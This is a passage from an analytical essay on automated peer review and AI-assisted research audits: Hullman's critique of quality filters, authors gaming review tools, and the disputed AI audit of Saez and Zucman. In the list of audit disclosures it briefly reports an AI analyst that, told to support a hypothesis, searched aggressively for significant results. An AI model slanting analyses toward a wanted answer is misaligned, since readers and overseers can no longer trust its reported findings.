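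Hullman distinguishes two uses of automated checks. Integrity filtering tests whether a paper is what it claims to be. The code should produce the reported numbers, the references should exist, and the text should not be copied. A paper that fails has a basic problem, but one that passes can still be wrong. Epistemic filtering uses machine-detectable features to judge how credible or valuable the science is, such as whether the result survives other analyses, whether it replicates, and whether the study was preregistered.

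Hullman examined 23 recent papers that connected detectable features with research quality and found that they often blurred the line between detecting a feature and using it to decide what happens to a paper. One proposed using "objective" measures of methodological rigour and coherence of argument to decide which papers get human review. Others would make acceptance depend on preregistration or on a result's consistency across many analyses. Showing that a tool can detect a feature doesn't show that the feature should determine a paper's fate. Udell (2026), in *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI*, similarly separates correctness and reproducibility from novelty and significance as goals of peer review.

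### Why the usual signs of quality are disputed

If 14 of 20 reasonable analyses of the breathing data give a significant difference, it doesn't follow that the claim has a 70% chance of being true. Someone chose those 20 analyses, so they are not a random sample, and experts often disagree about which ones belong. If only one of them suits the data, the other 19 can still produce a misleading majority. All 20 also use the same hand-marked memory tests, so marking errors could affect every result.

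AI makes it easy to run many analyses, which makes false discoveries harder to control. Hullman cites a model by Fishman and Sekeres in which a typical economics paper would need about 7,000 robustness checks, up from roughly 50, to keep the rate of false discoveries the same. No reviewer could judge whether all 7,000 were reasonable.

Replicability is disputed too, since real effects can fail to replicate and false ones can replicate. Hullman adds that a few attempts cannot establish how often a study would replicate in the long run, and that a claim may fail only because it is too broad. For example, a machine-learning method that "improves generalisation" may do so only on certain tests.

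Preregistration helps readers distinguish planned analyses from later ones, but Hullman denies that unplanned analyses are automatically suspect. They can be valid if researchers account for how they chose them when calculating the error rate. Requiring a plan would also penalise exploratory work. If the psychologist noticed that only people who had slept badly benefited from the exercise, that would be a useful lead, provided the paper presented it as one. AI could still help to enforce existing plans. Hullman cites an analysis of 201 articles, of which only 14% had a review that mentioned looking at the preregistration.

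These objections show that no single sign proves a claim true or false, but an imperfect sign can still be informative. If 80% of true claims and 30% of false ones replicate, a successful replication multiplies the odds that a claim is true by about 2.7.

Hullman's calculations support this point. Using a model fitted to psychology studies, she estimated how much an exact replication or a significant result would improve a reviewer's decisions. Both helped reviewers judge whether a study's signal was strong compared with its noise, but not whether the effect pointed in the right direction, possibly because most published effects already do. If 95% point the right way and a failed replication lowers the chance to 85%, a reviewer who needs only better-than-even odds will make the same decision either way.

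### How authors adapt

Authors will put effort into whatever a review tool rewards. If the tool scores the breathing paper by the share of analyses that support it, the psychologist can add ten near-copies of a supporting analysis. This raises the score from 14 out of 20 (70%) to 24 out of 30 (80%) without teaching anyone anything new.

A check becomes less informative as researchers learn how to get unsound papers past it. Suppose 80% of sound papers and 40% of unsound ones pass, so that passing doubles the odds that a paper is sound. If the pass rate for unsound papers rises to 70%, passing multiplies those odds by only 1.14.

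Hullman expects even honest authors, whose time is limited, to spend less of it on work that tools measure poorly, such as developing better theories or finding out whether a result applies elsewhere. The tools may also discourage promising ideas whose early results are weak. Copernicus's model of the solar system, for example, was at first less accurate than the one it eventually replaced. Hullman suggests that a robustness filter might have discouraged early work on language models, whose gains depended heavily on how researchers tested them.

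The 2026 blog post *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* predicts that acceptance rates will fall at first as AI finds problems that people missed. It also warns of perverse results if "science as checklist" becomes policy.

Baumann and colleagues want journals and conferences to stop using AI-generated reviews until tests show that authors can't game them. In their experiments, rewriting a paper with AI was enough to game the reviews. Hullman thinks no test can rule out gaming, because scientific quality doesn't reduce to a few stable measures. She would allow AI in review but require developers to explain how authors could exploit each measure and what the consequences would be.

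### What a review tool should state

Hullman's minimum standard is a description of how a detected sign should lead to a decision. For a tool that measures robustness, applied to the breathing study, it might look like this:

| What the developer states | Example |
|---|---|
| The question | Did the breathing group really do better on the test? |
| The sign | 14 of 20 analyses give a significant difference in the same direction |
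| The decision | If fewer than half do, the editor asks a statistician to look at the paper |
| The assumption | All 20 analyses are reasonable and answer the same question |
| How it can fail | All 20 use the same biased marking |
| How reviewers may misread it | As a 70% chance that the exercise works |
| How authors may adapt | By adding near-copies of successful analyses |

A stronger standard requires a mathematical model of the decision that shows how much the sign would improve a reviewer's choices if the assumptions were correct. Meeting either standard would not prove the assumptions correct. A developer could fill in every row with plausible guesses, but critics would at least know which guesses to challenge.

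Developers often reply that a human reviewer makes the final decision. Hullman answers that people rely too much on the information a system gives them, especially when they lack the time or expertise to check it. If a tool's developers cannot explain what a flag means, an ordinary reviewer is unlikely to work it out. She therefore wants reviewers to see examples of sound research that a tool flagged and poor research that it passed.

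### The case for automated assessment at scale

Human checking reaches very little of the literature. Even SCORE's teams replicated claims from only about 4% of the papers in the programme. Peer review covers more papers, but *Just Ask the Model* cites an estimate that it costs $1.5 billion a year in the United States alone, and describes editors who receive more submissions than their reviewers can handle.

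AI reviews may also be better than many human ones. The science-policy writer Roger Pielke describes a new study by Gary King and Steven Worthington, who compared AI reviews with detailed reviews by paid human experts. An AI judge preferred the AI review in all 134 comparisons, though this could reflect a bias toward AI writing. Former journal editors, who didn't know which reviews were written by AI, preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 comparisons. The AI reviews also contained substantially fewer incorrect claims.

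The Center for Open Science is following up SCORE with further projects, according to its *SCORE* page. One pilots machine assessments of replicability to find out their value and limitations. Another, *Lifecycle Journal*, is an experimental publishing platform on which independent human, machine and empirical services evaluate research at different stages. The Center also runs the public competition in forecasting replications.

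This approach addresses part of Hullman's criticism, because the Center tests machine forecasts against new data instead of assuming that certain features mark good science. But even an excellent forecast of replication isn't enough to decide what to publish. An editor may reasonably choose an important claim with a 30% chance of replicating over a trivial one with a 95% chance. The forecast is more directly useful for deciding which claims to test next, where a mistake wastes some money but doesn't suppress a paper.

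### The audit of Saez and Zucman

Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman are economists whose estimates of wealth and income inequality have influenced proposals to tax the very rich. In late October 2026, an anonymous auditor published *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, an AI-assisted examination of 138 papers. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra separately audited each paper. They recalculated headline numbers from the authors' files and sometimes the original sources, and checked whether cited works supported the authors' claims. A third AI agent tried to refute each reported problem, looked for additional problems and graded those that remained.

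The audit lists 2,035 problems and grades 147 as major, meaning they materially change a core number. Pielke reports that it divides the 147 into 53 defects and 94 contested choices. He also quotes its conclusion that none of the problems completely overturned a paper's central result. Most main findings kept their direction, but many headline figures changed.

Two of the audit's findings show why the distinction between defects and choices matters. A paper on a proposed British wealth tax assumes that households worth over £100 million already pay income tax equal to 0.2% of their wealth. The audit reports that the cited study, which anyone can check, uses 1.2% for households worth between £100 million and £1 billion, and that this rate would lower the estimated revenue from £10 billion to £8 billion.

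Another paper counts all corporate tax as paid by shareholders, while government agencies assume that workers and other investors bear part of it. Under the agencies' assumptions, the tax rate of the richest 1% fell by 8 to 10 percentage points after 1950, instead of 13. Economists can disagree about who bears the tax, so the smaller figure doesn't show that Saez and Zucman made a mistake.

The economist Tyler Cowen (2026) publicised the audit on 28 October in a blog post also titled *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, and called for "a radical revaluation of this work". His post quoted the totals but not the split between defects and choices or the conclusion that the main results generally survived. Later accounts omitted more detail. EconoTimes' *AI Audit Project Flags 2,035 Issues in Research* (2026) reported that 69% of the papers had at least one issue, but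 the audit appears to mean at least one major problem.

Zucman called the audit an "AI hit job", according to Pielke, and pointed out that it appeared six days before Californians voted on a tax on billionaires. *Proposición 40*, a column in the newspaper El Espectador, reports that he also said many of the "errors" were methodological choices, and that other economists had debated the papers and later research had improved on them. The audit's own figures support his point about methodological choices, since contested choices make up 64% of the major problems it lists. The timing is a reason to ask why the auditor chose these papers, but it can't show whether 0.2% or 1.2% is the right figure.

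The same column says that the Harvard economist Jason Furman used AI to examine the audit and found it biased, but doesn't explain how. Furman's check needs the same scrutiny as the audit.

A correction that changes the size of a result but not its direction can still matter for policy. KJZZ's *Two economists studied California's billionaire tax. They reached wildly different conclusions* (2026) reports that Zucman and his co-authors expected the Californian tax to raise about $100 billion, while Joshua Rauh and Benjamin Jaros expected it to cost the state $39 billion. Suppose those were the only possible outcomes and a voter gave the first a 30% chance. The expected gain would be 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 39, or about $2.7 billion. If the $100 billion estimate were a quarter too high, as the British one was by the audit's figures, the voter would expect a loss of about $3.3 billion. Revenue isn't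 the only consideration, since voters also care about inequality and health care. El Espectador reports that voters rejected the tax, with 53% against.

### How correct flags can mislead

Suppose a tax estimate of $10 billion contains two errors, one that raises it by $2 billion and one that lowers it by $2 billion. The errors cancel, so the estimate is right. An auditor who reports only the first error describes it correctly but will persuade readers that the right figure is $8 billion.

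The auditor's choice of papers can mislead in a similar way. For example, two rival groups of economists might each have 100 papers, of which 10 contain a serious error. If someone audits only the first group and publishes all 10 errors, the public hears of no errors in the second group, although the two are equally reliable. An auditor could also create publication bias by examining 20 groups of 100 papers, where each paper has a 10% chance of containing a serious error, and publishing only the worst group's result. By chance alone, that group would typically have about 16 flawed papers.

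The audit of Saez and Zucman reports that 97% of major and moderate errors with a clear direction overstate the paper's claim (703 overstate it and 19 understate it). This is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because the third agent graded each problem by how far it undermined the paper's headline claim. An error that made the claim too weak would not undermine it, so the agent had less reason to grade it as major or moderate. Publication bias also inflates published estimates in general. The 97% would be stronger evidence if the same procedure had given a much lower figure for economists who oppose wealth taxes.

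A random sample provides a fairer baseline. Hindustan Times' *AI is swallowing maths. Is economics next?*, a reprint from *The Economist*, describes a check of 100 papers chosen at random from those accepted by the top five economics journals in 2026. The research-checking firm Refine used several AI models, and a person looked over the serious errors. They flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, compared with about 15 per paper in the audit of Saez and Zucman, which listed 2,035 problems in total. Because the tools and definitions differed, these counts can't show whether Saez and Zucman are more or less careful than their colleagues.

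### What an audit should disclose

The audit lists as a fault in one paper that the auditor could not rebuild its numbers from public files. But Pielke notes that the auditor published no code or data either, and argues that replications must themselves be replicable. For authors and readers to contest an audit, the auditor should publish:

- How they chose the papers, and which other researchers they audited without publishing the results.
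- The instructions given to the models, the model versions and the number of attempts. Hullman cites an experiment in which telling an AI analyst in capital letters to support a hypothesis led it to search aggressively for significant results.
- The code and the exact data behind each recalculation.
- The problems that the third agent discarded, and the rules it used to grade the rest.
- The results of the same procedure on a random sample of comparable papers, with a human check of some of the flags.
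- Who did the work and who paid for it. Anonymity may protect an auditor from retaliation, but it also hides conflicts of interest.
- The authors' replies, and a dated list of corrections.

The exact data matter because official records change. When Pielke used AI to repeat his own 1999 study of hurricane damage, he updated the temperature record, the thresholds and the damage figures. The number of El Niño years between 1925 and 1997 fell from 22 to 20, but the main finding held. An auditor could have published the mismatch alone and called it an error, and Pielke could not have shown why the numbers differed without the data and code.
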